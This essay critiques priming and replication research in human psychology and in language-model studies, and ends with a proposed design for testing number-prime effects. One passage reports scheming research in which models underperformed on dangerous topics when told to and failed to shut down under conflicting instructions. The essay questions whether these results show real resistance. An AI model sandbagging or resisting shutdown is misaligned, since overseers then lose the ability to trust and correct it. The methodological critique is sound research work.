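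The all-Nazi lists are still hard to explain by format alone. In a printed example, Sonnet listed the guests, then identified the numbers as hate symbols and apologised for having gone along with them. This is good evidence that the numbers' meaning affected that response.

The codes may have been relevant to the task. The prompt labelled the numbers as examples of how the assistant answers questions. Someone who thinks of 14, 18, 88 and 1488 when asked for a number is probably a neo-Nazi, so a neo-Nazi guest list is a plausible continuation. A model that writes one has produced something harmful, but it has based its answer on evidence in the prompt. Presenting the same numbers as pages missing from a library book would remove most of that evidence.

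Abram describes the shift as subtle and graded, but a few extreme lists could produce the same average as a small change in every list. The printed Nazi list contains 19 guests that the program counted as dark. Five such lists in 100 runs would raise the average by almost one dark guest per list, even if the other 95 lists were unchanged. A count of how many lists contained 0, 1, 2 or more dark guests would show whether the change was widespread or confined to a few lists.

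The list of dark figures is also a problem because it includes HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the science-fiction set contained both 2001 and 9000. A model that invites HAL has responded to the film, but hasn't necessarily moved towards darker themes. The list also counts Napoleon and Julius Caesar as dark, so a shift towards famous rulers would look like a shift towards evil.

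With only one set of numbers per condition, nobody can tell which property of the set mattered. The arbitrary numbers all have three digits, whereas several of the others, such as 1066, 1488 and 1984, look like years and might bring historical figures to mind. Shuffling the order does not solve this problem. Abram would need several sets for each theme, and neutral sets matched for number of digits.

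The study also has only one outcome question, and guest lists are unusually open to associations. The results show that these examples can change who a model invites to dinner, but not that the same numbers would change its medical advice or its decision about the kettle. Abram leaves open whether the pattern extends to other tasks.

### Does GPT-4o have cognitive dissonance?

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people are said to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. According to the theory, someone who freely agrees to write an essay against their own view will move towards the essay's position to reduce the conflict. Someone ordered to write it can blame the order, so their view should change little.

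Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested GPT-4o for this pattern. The model wrote an essay of about 600 words for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, about the normal distribution. The experimenters then told it to ignore the essay and give its true view of Putin on four seven-point scales. They ran the conditions in matched groups on the same account and day because they had noticed that the model's ratings varied between accounts and from day to day.

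In the first study, with 50 conversations per essay type, the ratings moved towards the essay's view, with a *d* of 3.8 between favourable and unfavourable essays. Lehr and colleagues describe this effect as far larger than in people. That comparison is misleading, because the standard deviation here is between runs of one model, not between people. *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports gaps on the original scales of 1.5 points for Putin's overall leadership and 2 for his effect on Russia, which are substantial but less extraordinary than a *d* of 3.8 implies.

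The second study also manipulated choice, with 150 conversations in each of six conditions. The figures are average ratings of Putin in standard deviations, and higher figures are more favourable.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The gap in ratings of Putin between the favourable and unfavourable essays was 1.76 under orders and 2.32 with a choice, about a third larger. After subtracting the change in the control condition, choice added about the same amount to the effect of both kinds of essay, 0.29 for favourable and 0.27 for unfavourable. The choice wording raised ratings by about 0.1 even when the essay was about statistics, which made the uncorrected effect of choice look much larger for favourable essays (*d* = 0.98) than for unfavourable ones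 (*d* = 0.25).

Lehr and colleagues' argument for a humanlike process runs roughly as follows:

1. The ratings moved towards the essay.
2. This could be a "context window effect", in which favourable text makes later favourable text more likely.
3. Such an effect would be the same whether the model chose the essay or received an order.
4. The ratings moved further when the model had a choice.
5. The quality of the essays does not explain this. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated them for quality and favourability, and adjusting for its ratings left the choice effect almost unchanged.
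6. Part of the shift therefore resembles the human drive for consistency, and the model has some functional equivalent of a self.

Their data support the claim that choice mattered, but it is wrong to claim that a context effect would be the same whether or not the model had a choice. The offer or order stays in the context while the model produces its ratings, so it can affect them like any other text. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) make this objection in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They call the context window "a fact, not a rival hypothesis", since everything the model outputs in a conversation depends on it, and point out that small changes in wording often have large effects.

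Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first study three times, varying whether the model wrote the essay or the user supplied it. The ratings moved towards the essay in both cases, whether the experimenters used the chat interface, the programming interface, or a single message containing the whole exchange. So an essay can influence GPT-4o even if GPT-4o did not write it.

This counts against dissonance as an explanation of the basic shift, because nobody needs to justify an essay that somebody else wrote. But Lehr and colleagues had already accepted that the context might explain their first study. The new experiments did not compare offering a choice with giving an order, so they do not test the main evidence for a humanlike process. Saying that the context causes every effect also doesn't explain why offering a choice made this one larger, just as knowing that every human attitude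 depends on neurons doesn't settle whether dissonance theory is true.

Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that new data "invalidate" the critics' claim about the evidence. They also rejected the charge of anthropomorphism, since they had said only that the model mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. The original paper does contain that caution. Even so, evidence that authorship matters would not by itself establish something like a self, because a model can use the labels on a conversation to predict what each speaker would say next.

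The choice condition shows that GPT-4o's ratings depended on more than how favourable the essay was, which rules out the simplest version of the context explanation. But the prompts for the two conditions differ in politeness, in the reason they give and in whether they mention both sides, as well as in freedom. The choice prompt told the model that it could "freely choose", then added that the experimenters already had enough essays of one kind and needed more of the other. The no-choice prompt said that the model "must" write a particular essay and ended with "I insist".

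The study also used only one wording of the instructions for each essay in each condition, so even 900 conversations can't show that freedom of choice in general has this effect. Lehr and co-author Banaji told the Harvard Gazette that they had found the same result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. This shows that the result is not peculiar to Putin, but not whether it would still appear with a polite order that left out "I insist".

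Even if many wordings gave the same result, ordinary inference could explain it. An essay that someone chose to write is better evidence of their opinion than one they were ordered to write. A model that predicts what the writer would say next should therefore rate Putin more favourably after a freely chosen pro-Putin essay than after an assigned one. This prediction requires information about how writers behave, but not discomfort or a need to protect a self-image.

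Researchers could test this by telling the model that a third person, Anna, either chose to write the essay or was told to, and asking it to predict her rating of Putin. If the predictions showed the same pattern as the model's own ratings, there would be little reason to give those ratings a special explanation. Researchers could also insert the same essay into both the choice and no-choice conversations, which would remove every difference between the essays, including any that Claude 3.5 did not measure.

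The comparison with people is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Dissonance theory predicts little change in attitude when people have no choice about what they write, but about three-quarters of GPT-4o's gap between favourable and unfavourable essays appeared when it was ordered to write them. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual for people and may reflect a context effect. Only the remaining quarter, which appeared when the model was given a choice, fits the theory, and the evidence for it comes from one pair of wordings for each side.

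### What happened with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier field that neglected controls. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers taught apes to use signs and reported that the apes were learning language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The researchers recorded such moments without working out how often a meaningful pair of signs would occur by chance.

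The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for the same success with a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded the training sessions and counted the signs, and the videos showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right ones. Terrace also considered a simpler explanation, that apes make signs almost at random until somebody feeds or tickles them. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs long, and in it he repeatedly asked for an orange.

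Summerfield and colleagues find similar gaps in research on scheming, in which AI systems are said to secretly pursue harmful goals. In one study, models gave more wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects when the prompt told them to than when it told them to answer correctly. The study had a control condition, but the result shows only that models tend to follow instructions.

Summerfield and colleagues also discuss models that receive conflicting instructions, such as to complete a set of problems and to shut down partway through. Researchers have treated a failure to shut down as a sign of resistance to human control. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless subject, by telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model also wavers between the desserts, conflicting instructions are enough to explain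 the behaviour.

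## Failed replications and the appeal to hidden conditions

After a failed replication, researchers can conclude that the original result was a fluke, or that the effect depends on a condition the new experiment lacked. Psychologists use the term "moderator" for a condition that changes the size of an effect or determines whether it occurs. Many moderators are real. For example, coffee keeps some people awake and not others, partly because of how much they usually drink. But anyone can propose a moderator after any failed replication, so this explanation can be used to defend false findings as well as true ones.

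### How early failures became discoveries

The walking experiment had failed to replicate before Doyen and colleagues' null result of 2012. On Replication Index, Schimmack traces the failures back to *Seeing one thing and doing another* (Dijksterhuis and colleagues, 1998). In two experiments, people given an old-age prime walked slightly more slowly than people given a neutral one, but neither difference was significant. Another group, who also had to judge a particular old person (Princess Juliana, the Dutch Queen Mother), walked faster than both other groups.

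Dijksterhuis and colleagues made the faster walking their main result. They argued that the general idea of old people makes someone act old, whereas a specific old person prompts a comparison and has the opposite effect. The abstract reports the faster walking but not the missing slowdown. In the text, they called the weak result "somewhat surprising" and suggested that a judgment task between the prime and the walk had removed most of the effect.

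Three more articles followed the same pattern. Hull and colleagues (2002) reported slower walking only in people high in self-consciousness, the habit of attending to one's own thoughts and feelings. Cesario and colleagues (2006) used pictures and reported that people who liked the elderly slowed down while people who disliked them sped up. Jefferis and Fazio (2008) found that the effect depended on the rule for when to stop working on a set of anagrams. The basic comparison between the old-age prime and the control, shown in the table, was not significant in any of the three articles.

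| Article | Reported moderator | Basic effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Dijksterhuis and colleagues, 1998 | Judging a particular old person | 0.25 and 0.29 |
| Hull and colleagues, 2002 | Self-consciousness | 0.57 and 0.54 |
| Cesario and colleagues, 2006 | Liking for old people | 0.23 |
| Jefferis and Fazio, 2008 | Stopping rule for the anagrams | −0.05 |

These results don't show that the effect is zero. Their simple average is about 0.3, and small studies would often miss an effect of that size. But 0.3 is only a third of the average in Bargh and colleagues' two experiments, and readers of the four articles would hardly have known that the effect had shrunk. An interfering judgment task could explain the smaller effect, but it could also be that the first estimates, which came from very small studies, were too high.

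Bargh later cited several of these articles in support of his finding. The moderators still appear in teaching material too. *Florida Priming Effect*, by Schupp, Giannouli and Surendran, describes Doyen and colleagues' failed replication but concludes that the studies showed that priming depends on personality, motivation and attitudes.

### Why an interaction can appear without a basic effect

Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose a researcher repeats the walking study with equal numbers of more and less self-conscious students and gets these average times:

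| Students | Old-age words | Neutral words | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More self-conscious | 7.8 s | 7.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Less self-conscious | 6.9 s | 7.3 s | −0.4 s |

The basic effect is the average of the two slowings, and the interaction is the difference between them:

basic effect = (0.5 + (−0.4)) / 2 = 0.05 s

interaction = 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9 s

If each of the four groups has 25 students and walking times have a standard deviation of 1 second, the standard error is 0.2 seconds for the basic effect and 0.4 seconds for the interaction. The basic effect has a *z* of 0.25, which provides essentially no evidence of priming, but the interaction has a *z* of 2.25 and is significant. The researcher can report that priming depends on self-consciousness, although the words made almost no difference overall.

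Suppose the words slowed self-conscious students by 0.9 seconds and did nothing to the others. By the same arithmetic, the basic effect would be 0.45 seconds and the interaction 0.9, so both would have a *z* of 2.25. With groups of equal size, the interaction can be significant when the basic effect is not only if the words slowed one half of the sample and sped up the other.

Cesario and colleagues' account predicts a reversal in people who dislike the elderly, since they should hurry away. But if that account is right, nearly all of Bargh's unselected students must have liked old people for the effects to be so large. A reversal fits less well with the idea that priming affects only self-conscious people, though chance can easily produce a small reversal.

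Chance can also produce the whole interaction. If a prime does nothing and a researcher tests ten unrelated traits as moderators, there is about a 40% chance that at least one interaction will be significant, and the researcher will be able to think of an explanation for almost any trait.

### The argument that a failed repeat proves little

In January 2014 the journal Perspectives on Psychological Science published a special section on behavioural priming, in which several researchers defended the field. Joseph Cesario argues in *Priming, Replication, and the Hardest Science* that nobody should expect a prime to work in every setting and population. The brain evolved to respond to circumstances, so its response to a prime should vary with small details of the experiment and with who takes part. A theory could in principle predict this variation, but Cesario accepts that priming researchers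 did not yet have such theories. He concludes that other teams' failures to replicate were "uninformative at the current time".

Wolfgang Stroebe and Fritz Strack object to exact replication more generally. In *The Alleged Crisis and the Illusion of Exact Replication*, they argue that critics focus too much on particular effects and too little on the mechanisms behind them. The same words can mean different things to different people, so repeating the original materials may not recreate the original state of mind. According to the summaries in the Association for Psychological Science's *Perspectives on Behavioral Priming and Replication*, they prefer reproducing the theoretical conditions to repeating the exact procedure. Dijksterhuis called the evidence for behavioural priming overwhelming and wanted failed replications to prompt more research on moderators.

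Some failed replications do miss a condition that the effect obviously needs. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) describes an experiment on the wording of letters that asked for donations to a Korean charity. In the original study, 11.8% of recipients gave money. The replication used a mass email, and fewer than 0.002% gave. When almost nobody donates, whatever the wording, the experiment can't show which wording works better.

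But Cesario's argument also makes successful priming results hard to interpret. If no theory can predict when a prime should work, then when one does work, no theory predicted that result rather than a failure. Cesario partly accepts this, and writes that priming researchers have a duty to replicate their own effects directly and have neglected it.

Bargh's objections to Doyen and colleagues in 2012 were more specific, so people could check them, and Yong soon did, with help from commenters on Bargh's blog.

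Bargh's objection about attention was that Doyen and colleagues had told students to "go straight down the hall when leaving", and that this would make them think about walking and so cancel an automatic effect. Their paper does not contain those words. They wrote that the experimenters directed students to the end of the corridor. Bargh's own experimenter had told students that the lift was down the hall.

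He also thought the Belgian team had used too many old-age words, so that students might have noticed the theme. But Bargh had written in an earlier guide to priming methods that more primes make the expected behaviour more likely. He also suggested that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. This is possible. Doyen and colleagues had asked 80 people for adjectives about old age and used the most common answers, which only partly addresses the objection. Bargh and colleagues had not measured their own students' stereotypes.

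Axel Cleeremans, one of the Belgian researchers, later said that the team had run another replication to address Bargh's concerns and had again found no effect. Bargh appealed to "dozens if not hundreds of other conceptual replications". Those studies had changed the primes, the measures and the populations, often far more than Doyen and colleagues had. If the effect survived all those changes, it should also survive a slightly different instruction about the corridor.

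### Unknown moderators and the burden of proof

The psychologist Daniel Simons answered the defenders in the same special section with *The Value of Direct Replication*. He argues that any competent researcher should be able to reproduce a reliable effect with the same procedure and enough participants. Appealing to unknown moderators lets researchers dismiss any failed replication without examining it. Simons therefore wants researchers to assume that an effect will recur under the same procedure until there is evidence of a moderator. Mac Giolla and colleagues summarise his position as being that a team's replication of its own work is a reasonable start, but only other teams can verify the effect.

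Zwaan (2014) parodied the appeal to hidden conditions with a story about a die. Someone rolls a 20 and announces it as a finding. When a second person rolls an 11, the first replies that unknown factors must explain the difference and that the 20 is still an important discovery.

The parody is a little unfair, because psychologists do sometimes identify the unknown factors. A missing condition could easily explain a single null result. But to explain why none of the 52 close replications by independent teams succeeded, a hidden condition would have to be present in most of the original laboratories and missing from nearly all the others, even though the new teams copied the original procedures.

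Testing the proposed moderators does not always end the dispute either. *Priming Effects Replicate Just Fine, Thanks* (2016), a page on a statistics blog, gives an example from research on "unconscious thought", the claim that people make better complicated choices after a distraction than after careful deliberation. By its account, a 2011 meta-analysis proposed many moderators to explain earlier failed replications. A large 2015 replication took those moderators into account and found no effect. A review by Dijksterhuis and Strick then proposed new moderators.

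### Replicators have choices too

Replicators can also mislead. Bryan and colleagues point out that a failure to reproduce a famous result attracts more attention than a success, so replicators have a reason to prefer null results. They call pursuing such results "null hacking". A replicator can do this by choosing an unsuitable setting, an overly cautious test or an unstable statistical model. Preregistration only partly prevents this, because a replicator can preregister choices that are likely to hide an effect.

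Their evidence comes from a dispute about voting. Bryan reported in 2011 that more Americans voted after a survey that asked about "being a voter" than after one that asked about "voting". Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) describe the original evidence as two small field experiments. Gerber and other colleagues had earlier repeated the study with more than 14 times as many people and found no effect. However, they ran it mostly during uncompetitive primary elections, where being "a voter" may have had little appeal.

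Gerber's team then ran another experiment, with 3,078 people in four more prominent elections, and again reported no effect. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data. The published model started with 120 control variables, many of them closely related, such as whether someone had voted in each of 15 earlier elections. The software had to drop 25 of them, and the estimate then depended too heavily on about 7% of the participants.

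Bryan and colleagues used a specification curve: they ran every reasonable version of the analysis and looked at all the results together. They then shuffled the survey wordings among the participants thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce results as strong.

| Analyses included | Number | Significant | Median increase in turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that Bryan and colleagues considered reasonable | 270 | 51% | 3.6 points |
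| Those plus choices made by Gerber's team | 1,200 | 42% | 2.9 points |
| From the larger set, only people surveyed one or two days before the election | 218 | 99% | 4.2 points |

In the first two rows, results this strong appeared in 1.5% to 3.4% of the shuffled data sets. So the published null result did depend on an unusual model, and the data give some support for an effect. The evidence is moderate, however. All the tests are one-tailed, which roughly halves the p-values, and Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that they are not impartial, since the dispute is about Bryan's own finding.

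The last row looks impressive but is the least convincing. Bryan and colleagues excluded people surveyed three days before the election after an analysis of the same data had found little effect among them. Choosing the days on which an effect appeared makes the effect look more consistent than it is. Excluding election day was more reasonable, because many participants had already voted and the original study had used only the early morning of that day.

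This is a good reason to examine how replicators analyse their data, but it does little to defend behavioural priming. The professor and hostility replications used simple, preregistered comparisons, which left much less room for null hacking than a model with 95 control variables.

### When a moderator is a refinement

A moderator legitimately refines a theory if researchers name it beforehand, predict the direction of its effect, and then find that effect in new data. To explain a failed replication, the moderator must also have differed between the original experiment and the replication.

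The professor study shows how a proposed hidden condition should be tested. Earlier reruns had found a sex difference, and the 23-laboratory project tested it on new data and found no support for it as a moderator. Wyer warned in advance about the single packet in the hostility study, but whether it explains the result is still an open question, because answering it takes an experiment that varies the condition.

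The voting dispute involves both kinds of moderator. Before Gerber's team ran the second test, Bryan and colleagues had argued that the effect needs an important election, so that condition was fairly tested on new data. The difference between two days and three days emerged from the reanalysis, so it is a hypothesis to test at the next election.

Testing a moderator properly takes a large study. In the walking example, the standard error of the interaction was twice that of the basic effect. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many people as detecting a basic effect of the same size. The early priming studies were too small to test the basic effect, so they were even less suited to discovering what it depended on.

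### Anger in a gambling game

Studies of language models can turn a null result into a set of conditions in the same way. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether an emotional story changes how models play the Iowa Gambling Task, in which the player repeatedly draws from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money in the long run because of heavy penalties, and the other two pay $50 and make money. A good player gradually moves to the $50 decks. In the human study that inspired the experiment, happy people improved sharply early on, while sad people improved more gradually.

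Each model wrote a roughly 100-word story about a scene that would make it happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. The researchers inserted the story as the model's answer to "How are you feeling right now?" and then started the game. They used four small open models in three set-ups. One set-up gave the model a list of past results, another had it write out reasoning before each choice, and the third had it keep a short memo on strategy. Each model played 18 games per condition in each set-up. The comparison games had no story, so even a clear difference could have come from the presence of a story rather than its emotion.

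Emotion made no reliable difference on average. The paper reports 48 tests for anger, with four measures for each of the 12 combinations of model and set-up. Two were significant, both from the same combination, and chance alone would produce two or three.

The next part of the analysis begins, "Since no general pattern was found, we turn to look into the nuanced effects" of anger. Ho and colleagues report several:

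- In gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, angry players that started badly recovered less than neutral ones. The pattern was weak in one Qwen model and not significant in any model except gpt-oss-20b.
- With the list of past results, anger made both Qwen models try fewer decks in the first ten rounds (*d* of −0.85 and −0.87), but gpt-oss-20b and Llama tried more (0.33 and 0.56).
- In the same set-up, anger made Qwen2.5 7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds sooner (p = .0003), whereas gpt-oss-20b settled later.

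Ho and colleagues had a reason to focus on anger before they looked at the games, because the angry stories were strong and consistent in tone. But they did not predict the conditions under which anger mattered. Nothing in the human study suggested that anger would make Qwen explore less and gpt-oss-20b explore more, and they looked for these patterns only after finding no average effect. With 12 combinations, there is a 46% chance of at least one significant result on any single measure even if anger has no effect.

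The faster settling in Qwen2.5 7B probably isn't chance, since it would still be statistically significant after a correction for 100 tests. It may well be a real feature of that model in that set-up, but it only weakly supports a general claim about anger, because another model did the opposite. The finding about recovery from a bad start is less secure. The first 20 rounds took place after the angry story, so anger may have influenced which games started badly. If so, random assignment no longer ensures that the games with bad starts are comparable across conditions.

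Yet the abstract says that anger makes the agents "less sensitive to penalties for bad decisions", which sounds much broader than a significant result in one model.

The null result also doesn't rule out a small average effect. By the paper's calculations, the two simpler set-ups could reliably detect a change of about one or two cards in a block of 20. The memo set-up, which produced the finding about bad starts, needed a change of three or four cards. Over the first 40 rounds, the angry players did worse in nine of the 12 combinations, better in two and equally well in one. If anger had no effect, a split at least that uneven would have about a 7% chance of occurring. The average loss was about 2 points, or one card. The simple prediction that anger makes play slightly worse would be a better starting point for a new experiment than a different account of anger for each model.

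### Is capability a moderator?

In a study of number primes, Abram makes the bolder claim that models differ because susceptibility is "capability-gated", meaning that a model has to be capable enough before numbers such as 88 can make its list of dinner guests darker. Abram's evidence is that the primes changed the lists from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 but barely changed those from Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models.

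Three models are too few to establish a trend. If capability had nothing to do with susceptibility, the smallest model would still be the least affected one time in three. Anthropic may also have trained the models on different data or with different safeguards, so capability may not explain the differences between them. And the effect did not rise steadily with capability, since the shift in Opus, the most capable model, was two to four times smaller than in Sonnet.

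Abram attributes Haiku's low figure to a lack of cultural associations, and Opus's modest one to better judgment about relevance or stronger safeguards. With a separate explanation for each model, almost any ordering of the models could have been explained. The explanation for Haiku is easy to check by asking it what 88 and 1488 mean to neo-Nazis. If it answers correctly, a lack of associations is a less likely reason for its stable guest lists.

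The claim also serves to explain away an earlier null result. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the harmful effects of training on insecure code, also tried putting up to 256 examples of such code in the prompt instead. They found no effect in GPT-4o, and concluded cautiously that examples in a prompt either don't have this effect or would have to be more numerous. Abram suggests that GPT-4o may not have been capable enough. But the two studies also used different examples:

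| Model | Insecure code in the prompt | Number codes in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No effect with up to 256 examples | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | Darker guest lists with five examples |

Abram acknowledges the change of examples. Two of the four combinations of model and examples remain untested, so nobody can tell which change made the difference, and both results could be correct. Testing the other two would be a fair way to check whether capability moderates the effect, especially if researchers predicted the results first. Abram also proposes repeating the work on open models, where families with several sizes would allow a better comparison than three Claude models.

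### Rerunning an experiment exactly

Nobody can retest Bargh's New York students of the 1990s, with the same stereotypes and the same experimenter, to find out what made them walk slowly. Researchers who study language models can repeat an experiment almost exactly if the original team saved the weights, prompts, settings and program, because the weights don't change unless somebody changes them. Some variation remains, from sources such as random sampling and small differences between computers, but researchers can measure it by running the prompts again.

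Vague appeals to hidden conditions are much harder to defend with language models. If someone suggests that a prime works only at a low temperature, or only when the calendar sentence comes before the question about the kettle, anyone can vary that condition, often on the same day. All four models in Ho and colleagues' study are open and the code is public, so other researchers can check whether the reversal between Qwen and gpt-oss-20b holds up in several hundred new games.

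The advantage is lost if the model is no longer available. Closed models run on a company's computers, and the company can alter or withdraw them. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment in Nature Reviews Psychology, that relying on such models puts the reproducibility of psychological research at risk. They recommend prioritising open models and agreeing on reporting standards.

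The European Open Source AI Index gives the example of Anthropic's decision to deprecate Claude Opus 3, or schedule it for retirement. It notes that researchers ask for old models to stay available so they can repeat earlier studies, but that keeping them running goes against the companies' business interests. Opus 3 was one of the six models in Vaugrante and colleagues' replication of prompting techniques. In Sarkar's project, four of the eight models became unavailable within ten weeks.

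Even while a closed model is available, the system behind its name may change. Lehr and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's ratings of Putin varied between accounts and from day to day, and they couldn't inspect the system to find out why. If another team had failed to reproduce their result a month later, a change in the model would have been a plausible explanation that nobody outside OpenAI could test.

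When a model is withdrawn, researchers gain a new version of the hidden-moderator defence. If a priming effect doesn't appear in a newer model, the researchers who reported it can say that the old model was different. This will sometimes be true, as it may be for the prompt "Let's think step by step". But only a test on the old model can show whether the effect changed between models or the original result was wrong. Once the old model is gone, researchers can only repeat the study on its successor, which is at best a conceptual replication.

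## How to test a priming claim about a language model

Abram's claim that a few culturally loaded numbers can darken a model's answers is worth retesting. The original study used one set of numbers per theme and one outcome question, and adding more of both would take little work. A new study could test whether a model chooses the darker of two answers more often when two of the five irrelevant numbers in a prompt have dark associations.

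### The numbers, the questions and the scoring

The study needs about 40 sets of numbers, each in three versions. The versions share three neutral numbers and differ in the other two.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Dark | 88, 1488, 371, 517, 742 |
| Matched neutral | 53, 1463, 371, 517, 742 |
| Pleasant | 42, 1001, 371, 517, 742 |

The matched neutral version is the main control. The pleasant version shows whether any well-known numbers would have the same effect.

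Matched numbers should have the same number of digits and tokens. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) found that animals and numbers seemed to prime each other in two Qwen models, with correlations of 0.10 and 0.23. The correlations fell to −0.05 and −0.03 when Velmurugan controlled for the number of digits, so differences in length had created the apparent link.

Forty dark sets require 80 dark numbers, and there are far fewer neo-Nazi codes than that. The researchers would have to add other numbers, such as police codes for murder and years of massacres, so the experiment would test dark numbers in general. Abram's extremist set was already mixed, since 1312 stands for an anti-police slogan. Associations also depend on culture. For example, Abram lists 88 as a neo-Nazi code and 888 as lucky in China. The researchers should therefore ask each model what each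 number brings to mind, in separate conversations, before the main experiment.

The new prompts present the numbers as pages missing from a library book instead of as the assistant's own earlier answers. A smaller second experiment keeps the original format. If the shift appears only in the second experiment, the model is probably drawing conclusions about the speaker.

Each prompt ends with one of 40 new questions that have two possible answers. Half are about taste, such as whether a film club should show a prison drama or a cooking comedy. The other half are about decisions in which one answer is harsher, such as the kettle refund. People who don't know the hypothesis decide beforehand which answer is darker or harsher. The prompts never mention priming, and the questions are new so that the model is less likely to have seen the test before.

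None of the questions should ask for a number, because a number in the prompt can act as an anchor. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev judged a case of shoplifting after reading an irrelevant statement about the sum of two dice. Changing the sum changed the average punishment, even though Jev had picked the right option in all 500 responses to each of nine trick questions.

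The scoring rule is simple enough to set before the test. The model answers A or B, each pair of options appears in both orders, and the score is the percentage of replies that choose the darker option. Refusals and unclear replies count as not choosing it, and the researchers publish the full counts.

The dinner-party question can remain as a secondary outcome, but it needs a better scoring list. Abram's list contains "queen of France" twice, once as benign and once as dark. In Python, the later entry replaces the earlier one, so the phrase counts as dark. The list also includes fragments such as "so austen", for Jane Austen, which somebody presumably added after reading the models' answers. It is sensible to repair a scoring program, but whoever does it shouldn't know which numbers came before each answer.

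The study uses eight models, two each from the Claude, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the primary model because it showed the largest shift in the original study. If Anthropic has withdrawn it, the researchers must name a replacement before they start. They send each prompt in a new conversation so that no answer can affect the next.

### How many sets and how many runs

The calculation extends the earlier variance formula to cover questions as well as primes. With *m* pairs of dark and neutral sets, *q* questions, and *k* runs of each combination in each condition:

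Var(average effect) = *a*²/*m* + *b*²/*q* + *c*²/(*mq*) + 2*e*²/(*mqk*)

Here *a* is the spread of the effect between pairs of sets, *b* is its spread between questions, *c* is the extra spread between particular combinations of the two, and *e* is the spread between runs. Ong's pictures of kindness had a spread of about 5.6 points in one model. The difference between two such items would have a spread of about 8, so 8 is a reasonable starting value for *a*. The values of 8 for *b* and 10 for *c* are guesses that a pilot study should replace. For a choice between two equally likely answers, *e* is 50.

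Suppose the smallest effect worth finding is 6 points, as in the kettle example. The table shows what different designs would achieve in one model.

| Pairs of sets | Questions | Runs per combination and condition | Total runs | Standard error (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9,600 | 19,200 | 15.1 | 7% |
| 40 | 1 | 240 | 19,200 | 8.3 | 11% |
| 10 | 10 | 96 | 19,200 | 3.8 | 35% |
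| 40 | 40 | 6 | 19,200 | 1.9 | 87% |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 192,000 | 1.8 | 91% |

Forty sets with a single question are hardly better than one set, because nobody can tell how far the result depends on that question. The fourth design offers the best trade-off between power and the amount of testing. Running it ten times as often would add only 4 points of power. For experiments on people, *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* provides similar calculations.

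The value of repeated runs depends on the task. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each. About 80% of the problems passed every time or failed every time, so even unlimited runs would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Answers to evenly balanced questions vary much more from run to run. In the design with 40 sets and 40 questions, going from two runs to six raises power from 78% to 87%. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each item to measure how much results vary between items and between runs. They also show that the best number of runs per item grows with the square root of the cost of a new item relative to that of a run.

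Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees that a study needs dozens of items. He argues that five to ten can be more than enough in many situations if researchers choose them to rule out other explanations. He also wants studies to report the effect for every item. One experiment with 20 pairs of stories had found that people are more willing to reveal a secret wrongdoing if it was intentional. When Simonsohn plotted the effect for each pair, nearly half showed none. The largest effect came from a story about self-harm, where people may have spoken up to help.

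His advice improves this study too, because three sets containing famous hate codes could produce the whole shift and the average alone wouldn't show it. But if the effect varies as much as assumed here, ten well-chosen sets would leave a wide margin of error around the average. Using 40 matched sets and plotting all 40 results addresses both problems.

### What would count against the claim

If the assumptions hold, the 95% confidence interval will extend about 3.8 points on either side of the estimate. The researchers can therefore state three outcomes for the primary model in advance:

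- If the dark sets raise the score by less than 2.2 points compared with the neutral ones, the interval excludes 6, and the result counts against the claim.
- If they raise it by more than 3.8 points, the interval excludes zero. This supports the claim only if the dark sets also score significantly higher than the pleasant ones.
- Anything in between is inconclusive, and settling the matter would take a larger study with new sets.

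If the true effect is zero, the study has an 87% chance of the first outcome. A null result would then be informative, which it rarely was in the early priming studies.

The other seven models are secondary. For these the researchers can use the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below .05/7, the next below .05/6, and so on. This may reduce power in any one of these models to about 65%. If the effect appears only in an unexpected subgroup, such as large models answering questions about taste, that becomes the hypothesis for a new study.

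### What models make possible

Several features of this design would be difficult or impossible with people.

| What a model allows | What this removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The same question after the prime and after the control, in separate conversations | Differences between groups of people, and carry-over between conditions | The two prompts may differ in more than the intended meaning |
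| Reading output probabilities directly | Random variation between runs | Variation between sets and between questions |
| Rerunning a saved model | Hidden conditions that nobody can test | A flaw in the prompts recurs in every rerun |
| Changing the model's internal activations | The need to infer a mechanism from answers alone | The change may affect more than the intended concept |

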